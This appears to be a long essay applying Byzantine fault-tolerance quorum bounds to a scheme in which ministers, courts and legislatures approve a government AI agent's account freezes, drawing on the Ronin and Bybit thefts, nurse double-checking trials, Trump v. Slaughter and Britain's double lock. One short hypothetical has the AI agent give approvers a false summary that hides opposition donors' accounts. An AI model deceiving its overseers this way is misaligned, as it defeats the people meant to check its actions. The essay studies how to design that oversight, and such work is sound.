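Surviving one captured authority takes three approvers under the 2f + 1 bound and four under the 3f + 1 bound, but only three authorities are available. For the 400 accounts, which bound applies depends on how many gates there are and whether they share a record.

### One gate needs 2f + 1

Suppose a single program at the central bank counts the approvals for one freezing order. The designer wants the rule to withstand any f captured approvers, whether they try to force a wrongful freeze or block a proper one. This sets two limits on the threshold k:

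- The f captured approvers must be too few to force a freeze by themselves, so k ≥ f + 1.
- The n − f honest approvers must be enough to approve a freeze without them, so k ≤ n − f.

A threshold k can satisfy both limits only if f + 1 ≤ n − f, which simplifies to n ≥ 2f + 1. Surviving one captured authority therefore takes three approvers and a threshold of two, which is the 2-of-3 rule. Surviving two takes a 3-of-5 rule.

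Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) gives the same numbers for a service that takes requests from several copies of one program. If up to t copies may be faulty, there must be 2t + 1 copies, and the service acts once it receives t + 1 matching requests.

A captured committee gains nothing by sending contradictory answers to a single gate, because the gate counts at most one approval from each authority and a refusal has the same effect as silence. The accounts stay open by default, so the authorities never have to agree to refuse.

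Absences raise the number of approvers needed. If another u approvers may also be unavailable, n − f − u honest approvers remain, and the condition becomes n ≥ 2f + u + 1. With one captured authority and one vacancy, the system needs four approvers and a threshold of two, which is one more approver than the three branches provide.

The formula does not show how likely a second capture is. Schneider explains that engineers choose t from statistics on how often components fail, but nobody has comparable statistics for ministers or courts.

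The formula also assumes an honest gate. Zhu and colleagues warn that their count of the signers an attacker needs is invalid if the verifier is compromised or credentials are shared. Schneider's remedy is to replicate the gate and let whatever uses the output combine the results. His example is a wing flap with 2t + 1 actuators, which moves in the direction that most of them push. Three gate programs with different operators could similarly report to each bank. The bank would freeze an account when two of them agreed, but a captured authority can send a different message to each gate.

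### Several gates and no common record

Suppose every bank has its own copy of the AI agent and its own 2-of-3 gate. The minister approves order 17 with 400 names. The court examines the evidence and approves a version with only 350. The captured committee signs both. One bank receives the longer list, signed by the minister and the committee, and another receives the shorter list, signed by the court and the committee. Both gates apply the rule correctly, yet the first bank freezes the accounts of people the court had removed.

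The 3f + 1 bound guards against this kind of split by making any two quorums share an honest member. Here it would require four authorities and three approvals for each order.

Canada's account freezes in February 2022 also involved many separate decisions. Finance officials told the Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency (*Evidence*, 2022) that banks and other providers acted largely on information from the federal police, but each had to decide for itself whether a customer fell under the order. The providers froze about 280 accounts, credit cards and other products, worth about C$8 million in total, and had released them all by 24 February. The Federal Court of Appeal later called the implementation "ad hoc and fraught with confusion". A captured source could have deliberately given banks conflicting names, though the officials did not suggest that anyone had.

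A public log removes much of the need for a fourth authority. The authorities post their approvals to a numbered record that every copy of the agent reads, and only an authority's first approval of order 17 counts. If the committee posts its approval of the 400-name version first, its signature on the shorter version has no effect. Every bank then follows the same list, although the court was outvoted.

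According to *Recipe* (2025), Clement and colleagues showed in 2012 that reducing the number of members needed from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1 requires two safeguards. Members must be unable to equivocate, and anyone who receives a forwarded message must be able to verify who originally sent it. The log prevents equivocation, and digital signatures verify the original sender. *uBFT* (2022) confirms that 2f + 1 members are enough when both safeguards are in place.

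The log must be trustworthy, because a log under the minister's control could show different entries to different banks. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) proves that no protocol can improve on the 3f + 1 bound unless at least 2f + 1 members have access to a component that cannot have a Byzantine fault. *uBFT* recommends making the trusted part as small and simple as possible. Another option is to keep the log on four computers with separate operators, using a protocol such as PBFT. The 3f + 1 bound then applies to the computers, and three authorities are still enough.

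*Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (2021) describes a limit that applies even with a perfect log. If messages can take an unknown time to arrive, a group needs more than 3f members to guarantee that it will reach a decision and that an honest member proposed that decision. The freezing rule avoids this problem because any two approvals include an honest one, and the gate can wait if they don't arrive. An agent that must eventually return frozen money to its owner or pay it to a fraud victim can't wait indefinitely, so it could need four authorities even with the log.

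### Outvoting a court

A 2-of-3 rule treats the three authorities as interchangeable, so the minister and the legislature could freeze accounts after a court found no legal grounds for doing so.

Something similar seemed to happen in Britain in 2010. On 27 January, the UK Supreme Court held in *Her Majesty’s Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others (FC)* (2010) that the Treasury had exceeded its powers with an order allowing it to freeze terrorism suspects' assets on reasonable suspicion. The court refused to suspend its ruling and quashed the order on 4 February. The next day, the government introduced a bill that became law on 10 February. According to the explanatory notes to HM Treasury's *Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act 2010* (2010), the Act treated the Treasury's terrorism orders as valid until the end of that year. The quashed order had covered 13 people and about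 £16,000, and related orders covered another 20 people and about £135,000.

The judges objected that the Treasury was taking drastic measures without parliamentary scrutiny. The court's own summary describes the ruling as upholding Parliament's primacy over the executive in deciding when the state may restrict fundamental rights. Within a week, Parliament gave the orders a temporary legal basis through a public Act. This differs from the executive and legislature outvoting the court under a 2-of-3 gate, which would let a minister and a committee override a judge's finding about one person's account without changing the law.

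Waldron, in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, argues that legislation, adjudication and executive action each have their own role and integrity. Szabo, in *Patterns of Integrity*, describes the separation of powers as a cycle in which each branch performs a different necessary step, so branches must collude to abuse the power. This resembles unanimity more than a majority vote. He acknowledges that the arrangement makes government slower and less reliable, and considers it most useful where abuse does much more harm than an occasional failure to act.

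A designer can give the court a guaranteed role in several ways.

| Rule | Smallest group that can force a freeze | Smallest group that can block a freeze | Can the others override the court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of minister, court and legislature | Any two authorities | Any two authorities | Yes |
| Court, plus minister or legislature | Court and one other | Court alone | No |
| All three | All three | Any one authority | No |
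| Minister and two of three judges | Minister and two judges | Minister alone | No |
| Two of three judges, plus minister or legislature | Two judges and one other authority | Two judges, or minister and legislature | No |

If every freeze requires the court's approval, a captured court can block them all, and so can a vacancy on a court with only one judge.

Counting judges separately helps. Under the rule that requires approval from the minister and two of three judges, one corrupt judge can neither force nor block a freeze, and one judge's illness doesn't delay it. The minister can still block a freeze alone, perhaps to protect a friend's account.

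The last rule in the table removes that weakness as well, because no single judge or authority can force or block anything. An attacker would need three of the five approvers to force a freeze and two to block one, for a total of five. The total under a plain 3-of-5 rule is six, so guaranteeing the court's role reduces protection by one point. The calculation assumes that an attacker has to capture the judges one at a time. If a single threat would sway all three, they count as one approver.

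The objection therefore rules out a plain 2-of-3 rule for most constitutions, but not a design that uses qualified sets, which allow for unequal approvers.

### Two factions that no rule can resist

Suppose one faction might capture the minister and the legislature together, while a rival faction might capture the court. Only one of them will succeed, but the designer doesn't know which. No rule can protect against both wrongful and blocked freezes, because any rule must say whether approval from the minister and the legislature is enough without the court:

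1. If it is enough, the first faction can force a wrongful freeze.
2. If it isn't enough, every freeze needs the court, so the second faction can block a proper one.

Adding judges doesn't help if the second faction captures the whole court. The same argument applies whenever every approver belongs to at least one of two groups that might be captured.

A suitable rule always exists if no two of the groups that might be captured include every authority between them. The gate allows a freeze exactly when all the authorities that haven't approved it belong to one group that might be captured. The honest authorities can then always get a proper freeze through, because everyone else belongs to the captured group. The captured group can't force a freeze by itself, because that would require all the authorities outside it to belong to a second such group, and the two groups would then include everyone.

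This is the same two-group condition that Hirt and Maurer found for joint computations. It implies the 2f + 1 bound, because two groups of f can include everyone exactly when n is 2f or less.

The first faction is easy to imagine in a parliamentary system, where the governing party usually controls both the ministries and a majority in the legislature. The law may name three authorities, but they provide only two independent approvals when that party controls two of them.

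An independent fourth authority, such as an ombudsman, would make protection possible. The rule could require two of three approvals: one from the minister and the legislature acting together, one from the court and one from the ombudsman. Neither faction could then force or block a freeze alone, nor could someone who captured only the ombudsman. But the minister, the legislature and the ombudsman could together override the court. Giving the court a veto would prevent that, but it would also let whoever captured the court block every freeze, no matter how many other authorities the designer added. A country therefore has to choose between guaranteeing the court's consent and being able to act properly when someone has captured the court.

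*AgentCity* (2026) proposes governing economies of AI agents through three branches, and acknowledges that the design has no structural defence left if all three are compromised. One honest branch is a weak requirement, but that branch can prevent wrongful acts only if it has a veto. A captured branch could use the same veto to block every proper act.

This impossibility applies equally to computers, so it is no reason to reject the comparison with them. It means that under some combinations of threats, the designer must choose between two failures. If freezing the accounts of opposition donors is worse than letting a fraudster escape, the designer should require the court's approval and accept that a captured court could block proper freezes.

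### Honest disagreement about the law

Schneider calls a component faulty once its behaviour no longer matches its specification. Identical copies of a program that receive the same requests in the same order should give the same answer, so if their answers differ, at least one copy is faulty.

Courts and legislatures have no such shared specification, as Canada's use of emergency powers in 2022 illustrates. The cabinet judged that the protests met the legal test for an emergency, and the House of Commons confirmed the declaration by 185 votes to 151 (House of Commons of Canada, *Vote No. 32*, 2022). A public inquiry under Paul Rouleau also concluded that the government had met the test, according to CTV News' *9 things you might have missed in the Emergencies Act inquiry report*. The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling, and the Supreme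 Court of Canada has yet to review it.

These bodies can disagree even when all of them are honest and careful, and the Supreme Court could still reverse the lower courts. If the cabinet, the Commons and a court had voted under a 2-of-3 rule, according to the views they later expressed, the freezes would have gone ahead. A rule requiring the court's approval would have stopped them. When honest authorities disagree about the law, the threshold determines which view prevails, whereas in the computer setting it protects an answer that is already correct.

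Some disagreements have a correct answer, such as whether an account belongs to a named suspect. A designer can treat an honest mistake about such a question as another fault. The 2-of-3 rule cannot tolerate that mistake if someone has already captured another authority, but a 3-of-5 rule can withstand one captured approver and one honest mistake.

Disagreements about quantities can also be managed. If a system receives 2t + 1 sensor readings, of which at most t are faulty, Schneider suggests using the median, which always equals a correct reading or lies between two of them. If the court would freeze the accounts for 6 months, the minister for 24 months, and a captured committee for 100 years, the median is 24 months, and no demand from the committee could move it outside the range of 6 to 24 months. The median can settle the length of a freeze but not whether the freeze is lawful, because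 there is no value between lawful and unlawful.

Szabo's essay *liar resistant government* (2009) proposes Byzantine protocols for the steps of government that follow objective rules, such as recording property transfers and securing chains of evidence and command. He calls these steps "dry" and contrasts them with the "wet" parts of law, which depend on subjective judgement. Checking that the court signed order 17 and that every bank has the same 400 names is a dry step, while deciding whether the evidence justifies the freeze is largely a wet one.

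Because honest authorities can disagree, the analogy fails as a way to establish that a freeze is lawful. It still holds for establishing who approved the freeze and how many captured authorities could force one through. Szabo also describes networks that detect liars and exclude them. A government that applied this idea to legal judgements could end up classifying an independent court as faulty for often disagreeing with the other branches.

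### Disputes over who the authorities are

All these calculations start from an agreed list of n approvers. Szabo warns that if a network doesn't firmly identify its participants as separate individuals, a few liars can control many members, which he calls the sock puppet problem. In a government, the doubt is more likely to be about who holds an office. After a disputed election, two people may both claim to be the minister, or two assemblies may both claim to be the legislature.

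Routine changes to the list of approvers need only careful design. *Asynchronous Reconfiguration with Byzantine Failures* (2020) describes systems in which a quorum of the current members must sign any change to the list. Under suitable quorum rules, two conflicting changes can't both succeed, though both may fail if members propose them at the same time. Changing the list should require at least as many approvals as a freeze does. If a minister could add two loyal approvers to a 2-of-3 group on his own authority, he could then force any freeze, even if the threshold rose to three.

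With only three authorities, a captured committee could sign two conflicting lists, just as it signed two versions of order 17. List changes therefore belong in the same public log as the freezing orders.

A disputed succession is harder to handle, because a quorum's certification of the next list convinces only people who accept the current one. Rival legislatures could each produce valid signatures and call the other an impostor. Szabo accepts that when colluding liars overwhelm a Byzantine protocol, people need an outside "meta-protocol" to work out who is lying and repair the network. In a state, that might mean a new election or a political settlement.

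The analogy fails here because the theory provides a way to count members' votes but not to determine who is entitled to be a member. Until someone settles the dispute over membership, the gate's operator has to choose which claimant's key to accept, so a clerk at the central bank could end up deciding which claimants make up the legislature.

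## When approvals are not independent

Under a 2-of-3 rule, an attacker needs two approvals but may not have to obtain them separately. A single threat, employer or forged document can sometimes sway several approvers at once.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of capturing each of the minister, the court and the committee, and that capturing one makes the others no easier to capture. Under 2-of-3, he can force a wrongful freeze by capturing exactly two of them, which has a chance of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, or all three, which has a chance of 0.1³ = 0.1%, for a total of 2.8%. Under 3-of-3, he needs all three, so the chance is 0.1%.

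If there is also a 5% chance that a single event captures all three at once, the old odds apply only in the other 95% of cases. The risk under 2-of-3 becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or about 7.7%. Under 3-of-3 it becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%.

Some of this increase occurs because each approver's total risk has risen from 10% to 14.5%. The last column of the table removes that effect by lowering the separate risk to about 5.3%, which brings each approver's total back to 10%.

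| Rule | Separate risks only | Common cause added | Common cause, same total risk per approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 10% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.09% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

No choice of k or n brings the risk below 5%, because the common cause captures everyone. Making the common cause less likely can therefore do more good than raising the threshold. Halving its probability to 2.5% reduces the risk under 2-of-3 to 5.2%, almost as low as under unanimity with the original 5%, without giving every authority a veto.

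Having one approver whom the common cause cannot affect also helps. If the 5% event captures only the minister and the committee, the risk under 3-of-3 falls to about 0.6%, because the attacker still has to capture the court separately. The risk under 2-of-3 stays at 7.7%, because the attacker needs only two approvers.

These percentages are invented, but several cases show where common causes come from.

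### Four keys in one company

Ronin is a blockchain network linked to the online game Axie Infinity. In March 2022, withdrawals from its bridge, which held users' deposits, needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), one company, Sky Mavis, ran four of the validators, and a separate organisation, Axie DAO, ran another.

In November 2021 Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf during a busy period. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. An attacker who gained control of Sky Mavis's systems on 23 March 2022 therefore obtained five signatures, and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a digital dollar. Ronin did not notice until a user could not make a withdrawal, and it disclosed the loss six days after the theft. The stolen funds were worth about $540 million when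 they were taken, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer as *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), and roughly $625 million when Ronin disclosed the loss, according to Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M*.

Counting keys, the thief needed five captures. Counting organisations, he needed at most two, and the forgotten permission reduced that to one.

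Ronin raised the threshold to eight of nine, which made theft harder but also let any two validators block a withdrawal. Sky Mavis could therefore have blocked one alone. Ronin had originally chosen five because some validators fell behind the network or got stuck, and a threshold of eight makes that problem worse.

Ronin also blamed the small number of validators in its updates. *Back to Building* reports an increase to 11, with a target of 21 within three months and more than 100 eventually. More validators help only if different parties control them. Under the 5-of-9 rule, Sky Mavis's four keys were too few to force or block a withdrawal, but that limit no longer held once one party could sign for another.

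A similar delegation could easily happen with the 400 accounts. The committee's clerk might let the ministry's computer enter routine approvals for the committee during a busy month and forget to withdraw the permission. The gate would still receive two correctly labelled approvals, but both would come from the ministry. An expiry date on every delegation would limit the damage.

### Three signers and one screen

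Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost even more money, although nobody had to bribe a signer or steal a key. On 21 February 2025 it was making a routine transfer from a multisignature wallet, in which each approver signs with a separate key. The chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives all had to approve the transfer.

In the Bybit theft, the screen showed the signers the correct destination, according to a company statement quoted in Kitco's *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025). The transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. Bybit (2025) put the loss at over 400,000 ether and a related token, worth more than $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

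All three executives relied on software from the same outside provider. Additional signers using that software would probably have approved the transfer too, because they would have seen the same false information. The signatures were valid, but the message a key signs can differ from the one shown on the screen.

When an act requires k approvals, fewer than k approvers should depend on any one source, so that a single false source cannot force the act. Unanimity is easier to protect in this respect. A 3-of-3 rule needs only two separate sources, because one false source can then mislead at most two approvers. A 2-of-3 rule needs three sources, one for each approver, because any two misled approvers can authorise the act.

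Suppose the AI agent prepares a summary of its own request for the minister, the court and the committee. The summary describes 400 fraud suspects, but the order contains the account numbers of opposition donors. Three conscientious approvers could read the summary and approve the order. The court's staff could discover the substitution by looking up the account numbers in the banks' records.

### Relying on the other checker

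Approvers with separate keys and separate information can still fail together if each expects another to do the checking. Hospitals have measured this problem among nurses. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient, so that either can stop a wrong dose.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In 41 two-hour simulations, pairs of nurses prepared medicines containing planted errors. They worked both with one nurse checking alone and with two nurses checking every detail separately. Across 1,160 doses, they had 640 chances to detect an error.

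| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught by two |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The second check helped overall, but only because of the experienced nurses. The drop among early-career nurses could be due to chance.

If each nurse caught 66.3% of errors and their misses were independent, two nurses would catch 1 − 0.337² = 88.6%. Pairs actually caught 77.7%, about half the expected gain over one nurse. Reduced effort, which psychologists call social loafing, explains some of the shortfall. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they checked first and knew that a colleague would check after them. Some errors are also hard for anyone to spot, so a pair would miss more than the calculation predicts even if both nurses tried their hardest.

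The trial tested double-checking under favourable conditions, but in ordinary work a second check is rarely separate from the first. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes an observational study of more than 5,100 doses given to over 1,500 children by 298 nurses. Hospital policy required separate checks for nearly 70% of the doses, but nurses checked separately in only 1% of those cases. In 93%, they shared information as they checked, which makes it easier for one nurse to repeat the other's mistake. Required checks were not measurably associated with fewer errors.

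In the same study, however, the odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses asked for a second check that the rules didn't require. They may have asked when they were unsure, which is when a colleague's attention is most useful. But the study was observational, so it can't prove that the second check caused the difference.

Westbrook argues that hospitals should end mandatory double-checking and let nurses decide when they need it. She cites a 2024 study, by Leah Konwinski and colleagues, of an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines. The study covered 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors, deaths or lengths of stay. A study of that size could still miss a small rise in very rare, serious mistakes, which are often the reason for requiring a second person.

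*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) found too little evidence to show that double-checking reduces errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that the review showed a shortage of good studies, and it continued to support selective use of double checks. An older comparison, summarised in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one, but the researchers who made it questioned whether so small a difference mattered in practice.

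These findings support asking each authority to decide on a government freeze before it sees the others' answers. A committee that receives an order already approved by the minister and the court has less reason to read it closely. Sah and Stiglitz's result that approving in turn gives the same outcomes as approving together holds only if earlier approvals don't influence later ones.

The approvers may also be reviewing different things, so a freeze can have three approvals even though nobody has checked the 400 account numbers. Someone needs to be explicitly responsible for that check, and a second person should repeat it if a mistake would do serious harm.

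An authorization gate can't detect whether approvals were independent or attentive. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that a record of a completed check doesn't establish either. Low refusal rates, such as those of the British judicial commissioners who review surveillance warrants, are similarly ambiguous because they could reflect careful applications or lenient approvers.

### When more guards mean less security

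After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons.

Adding a guard also adds a person with access who might help an attacker. If each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 9.5% among 100 guards and 18.1% among 200. Under a threshold rule, an attacker needs k disloyal people to cooperate, which reduces this danger only if k rises with the number of approvers.

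**Social shirking.** Guards may be less vigilant when they expect others to notice a problem, as the nurses in the simulations were.

**Overcompensation.** People may take greater risks because they feel better protected. An official who knows a court will review the freeze might submit a weaker case, or a legislature might give an AI agent wider powers because three authorities have to approve its actions.

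*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as it gained guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. The simulation shows that the reasoning is coherent but does not measure how often real guards behave this way.

For extra guards to reduce security, the harm they cause also has to outweigh their benefit. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn suggested further drawbacks, such as weakening guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. He cited interviews indicating that some of these problems had appeared at American nuclear plants after 2001. Yet he concluded that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that adding guards would bring no substantial security benefit. Sagan also acknowledged that the arguments don't rule out such a benefit.

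In the hospital trial, two nurses caught more errors than one, but fewer than they would have if their checks had been independent. This also suggests that a third authority can be worth having even if the others sometimes rely on it, though the designer should expect less from it than the formulas predict.

### The power to dismiss

Suppose the minister can dismiss the other two approvers at will and choose their replacements, and both would rather approve a bad freeze than lose their jobs. Anyone who captures the minister can then get all three approvals, and the threat of dismissal may be enough to do it. The chance of forcing a freeze under 3-of-3 is therefore 10% rather than 0.1%, the same as if only the minister's approval were required.

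Dismissals can also come quickly. On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who audit and investigate federal agencies. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, but he didn't. In September a federal judge found the dismissals unlawful but refused to reinstate the officials, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again. The episode shows that one person can remove many overseers in one evening and that a notice requirement may do little to stop it. It isn't an example of a threshold rule failing, because inspectors general don't approve decisions.

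A stronger protection is a law that allows dismissal only for a stated cause. Congress gave this protection to the five members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. They served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

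On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection violated the separation of powers. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection. Under the ruling, the president must be able to remove at will officials who exercise his executive power.

The court left some questions open, including the status of specialised courts whose judges lack life tenure. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, because of the bank's distinct history. Both sides of the court attacked this exception. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should have it, while Clarence Thomas called the *Cook* ruling "an unprecedented incursion on the Executive Branch", as the ABA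 Journal reports.

The ruling matters for any American law that would create a commission to approve the acts of government AI agents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court said that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A commission that had to approve freezes on private accounts might well fit that description, in which case the president could dismiss its members. He still could not dismiss federal judges with life tenure or members of Congress.

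### Removal as democratic accountability

The court bases its case for removal on accountability to voters. They elect the president, who needs subordinates to carry out the laws. If he can dismiss those subordinates, voters can hold him responsible for what they do. An official he cannot dismiss may defy him for years without facing an election.

Splitting power can also hide who is to blame. The court quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". It also says that agencies independent of the president often become more subservient to Congress, so protection from one authority may only strengthen another's control.

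The dissenters answered that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the historical record shows a wider range of views than the majority admitted. They and Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given such agencies so much power without protecting their members. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Congress created many agencies assuming they would have some independence.

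The accountability argument is strongest for officials who carry out the president's policies and weaker for an approver whose job is to refuse the president's unlawful orders. An election comes too late to protect people whose accounts are already frozen, and freezing the accounts of opposition donors could help decide that election. Still, an approver whom nobody can remove could block every proper freeze indefinitely, so a designer needs a way to remove approvers without leaving the decision to one person.

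Fixed terms are one way to slow a new government from appointing a majority. If five seats have seven-year terms spaced evenly, one seat falls vacant every 1.4 years, so the government would need between 2.8 and 4.2 years to fill three of them, assuming nobody leaves early. There is no such delay if the government can dismiss members at will.

The effect of firing members also depends on how the law counts votes. When Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya, the commission had two Republicans and two Democrats. If a body decides by a majority of its sitting members, such a dismissal turns a 2–2 deadlock into a 2–0 approval. If the law instead required three approvals from five seats, the two remaining members would be one vote short. The president could then stop the body from approving anything, but couldn't force an approval until he had filled a seat.

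The Congressional Research Service identifies two similar rules that Congress could still adopt: a minimum number of members present and a supermajority vote. Many commissions reserve a bare majority of seats for the president's party, so a rule requiring four votes out of five would normally make that party seek agreement from the other party. Dismissing the two minority members would leave only three votes, one too few. Both rules make it easier to block decisions, and the Service warns that agencies might act slowly or not at all. Neither rule protects against a president who wants the agency to do nothing.

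### Letting the current members decide

In computing systems that can change their membership, a quorum of the current members must sign the new list, so no member can change it alone. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a minister who wanted to replace a hostile committee would need either the court or the committee itself to agree.

This makes a single captured minister much less dangerous, but anyone who captures a quorum, even briefly, can expel the honest members and stay in control. A higher threshold for membership changes reduces that risk. If a freeze needs three of five approvals and a change of members needs four, three captured approvers can force freezes but cannot expel the two honest ones. The higher threshold also means that if two approvers are captured, the three honest ones cannot remove them.

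Unlike computers, government approvers also need to be accountable to voters. If current approvers chose all their successors, an elected government might never gain influence over them. A state could instead let elected bodies appoint approvers and require several authorities to agree before removing one.

For American executive officials, that arrangement faces a century-old precedent. A law of 1876 required the Senate's consent to remove certain postmasters. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Myers v. United States* (1926), after Woodrow Wilson dismissed a postmaster without that consent, and reaffirmed the decision in *Slaughter*. The president can therefore dismiss senior officials alone but generally needs the Senate's consent to replace them. If the threshold were fixed and the president could not install temporary replacements, dismissing the approvers would leave the 400 accounts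 open. If the law instead let the AI agent proceed whenever too few approvers were in office, the same dismissals would allow it to freeze the accounts.

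## Laws that already require several authorities to agree

Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judge must normally approve a minister's decision to order a phone tap before the warrant takes effect. This "double lock" also covers hacking into devices and several kinds of bulk data collection. It is a concurrence requirement, a legal rule that an act needs the agreement of more than one public authority. The judges' office publishes annual figures, which offer a rare chance to see how such a rule works in practice.

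### Britain's double lock

The government's *Interception of communications code of practice* sets out the steps for tapping a particular person's communications:

1. An intelligence agency or police body applies for a warrant. It must present the case fairly, including information that weakens it.
2. A minister decides whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. The permitted grounds are national security, serious crime, and economic well-being where it also bears on national security. The minister must consider whether less intrusive methods would work.
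3. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, reads the same application and reviews the minister's conclusions.
4. If the commissioner approves, the minister may issue the warrant.

The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review. Broadly, that means asking whether the minister could lawfully and reasonably have reached those conclusions, a less demanding test than deciding the case afresh. The code adds that the review must be careful enough to satisfy the Act's privacy duties, but a commissioner could still properly approve a warrant she would not have issued herself.

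A judicial commissioner who refuses a warrant must give written reasons. The minister can then drop the warrant or refer it to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the judicial commissioners and whose refusal is final. The minister can block a warrant alone, but the judicial commissioners usually need two refusals to do so. The second review guards against one judge's mistake, but it also gives the minister another chance to get a bad warrant approved.

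A minister can issue an urgent warrant alone when there is no time to reach a commissioner. The code allows this for an imminent threat to life or of serious harm, such as a kidnapping, or for a brief opportunity to gather intelligence, such as when a drug shipment is about to arrive. A commissioner must review the decision within three working days after the day of issue. If the commissioner refuses, the tap must stop as soon as possible, the minister cannot appeal, and the commissioner may order the agency to destroy what it collected.

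The urgent route turns a 2-of-2 rule into a 1-of-1 rule for up to three working days. If it were used to freeze the 400 accounts, the damage would be easier to undo than that of an unjustified phone tap, because a bank can release the money, whereas whoever listened to the calls would still know what was said. A freeze of three working days could nevertheless stop an opposition party from paying for its last advertisements before an election.

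**Substitutes for the prime minister.** Tapping a member of parliament requires a third approval, from the prime minister. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* lets the prime minister designate up to five Secretaries of State, the most senior ministers, as substitutes. A substitute can act only if the decision is urgent and the prime minister is either incapacitated or unable to reach secure communications. So if the prime minister rejects a warrant, officials cannot take it to a substitute.

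The minister deciding whether to issue the warrant cannot also stand in for the prime minister. This rule avoids the weakness in the Israeli and Chinese nuclear arrangements, where one person has held both posts that were supposed to check each other. Substitution does not protect against a captured prime minister, because the prime minister chooses the substitutes and can revoke their designation.

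### One refusal in 3,059

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) supports the commissioners and inspects the agencies. The commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

| Type of application, 2024 | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | 3,059 | 1 |
| Targeted equipment interference (hacking) | 3,036 | 8 |
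| Keeping legally privileged material | 144 | 3 |
| Bulk personal datasets, class warrants | 90 | 1 |

The commissioners refused about 0.2% of some 7,200 applications, counting every power for which the report gives both figures. They also asked for clarification in 93 cases, and approved most of these after the applicant supplied enough information or revised the application. The urgent route was used for 264 of the interception warrants (9%) and 565 of the hacking warrants (19%). These are the latest figures in IPCO's *Annual Reports*, which listed no report for 2025 as of early August 2026.

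The low number of refusals could mean that agencies and ministers' departments drop weak cases because a judge will read the ones they submit, or that approval has become routine.

The refusal rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it depends on both what share of applications are improper and what share of those commissioners catch. Commissioners would refuse about one interception application in 3,059 if 1 in 100 were improper and they caught only 3% of those, but also if 1 in 2,750 were improper and they caught 90%. The double lock would be nearly useless in the first case and highly effective in the second.

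The report also gives some limited evidence from requests for communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and where. IPCO's own staff, rather than the judges, decide most of these requests. In 2024 they rejected 65 out of about 320,500 but returned 29,129, or 9%, for more work, most often because the applicant had not shown that the data was necessary. Reviewers can therefore reject very few requests and still correct them regularly. The 93 clarifications under the double lock were only about 1% of applications, but a minister's department has usually examined those warrants already and may have corrected them.

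The commissioners refused 2% of requests to keep legally privileged material, such as a suspect's messages to a lawyer. Agencies make these requests to a commissioner without a minister approving them first. The higher rate might show that ministers filter out weak applications for other requests, or that commissioners are more willing to refuse an agency than a minister. There were only three refusals, so the difference might also be due to chance.

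A direct test would work better. As in the hospital trial of double-checking, IPCO could mix deliberately flawed applications with the real ones and count how many the commissioners refused.

### What the second approver gets to see

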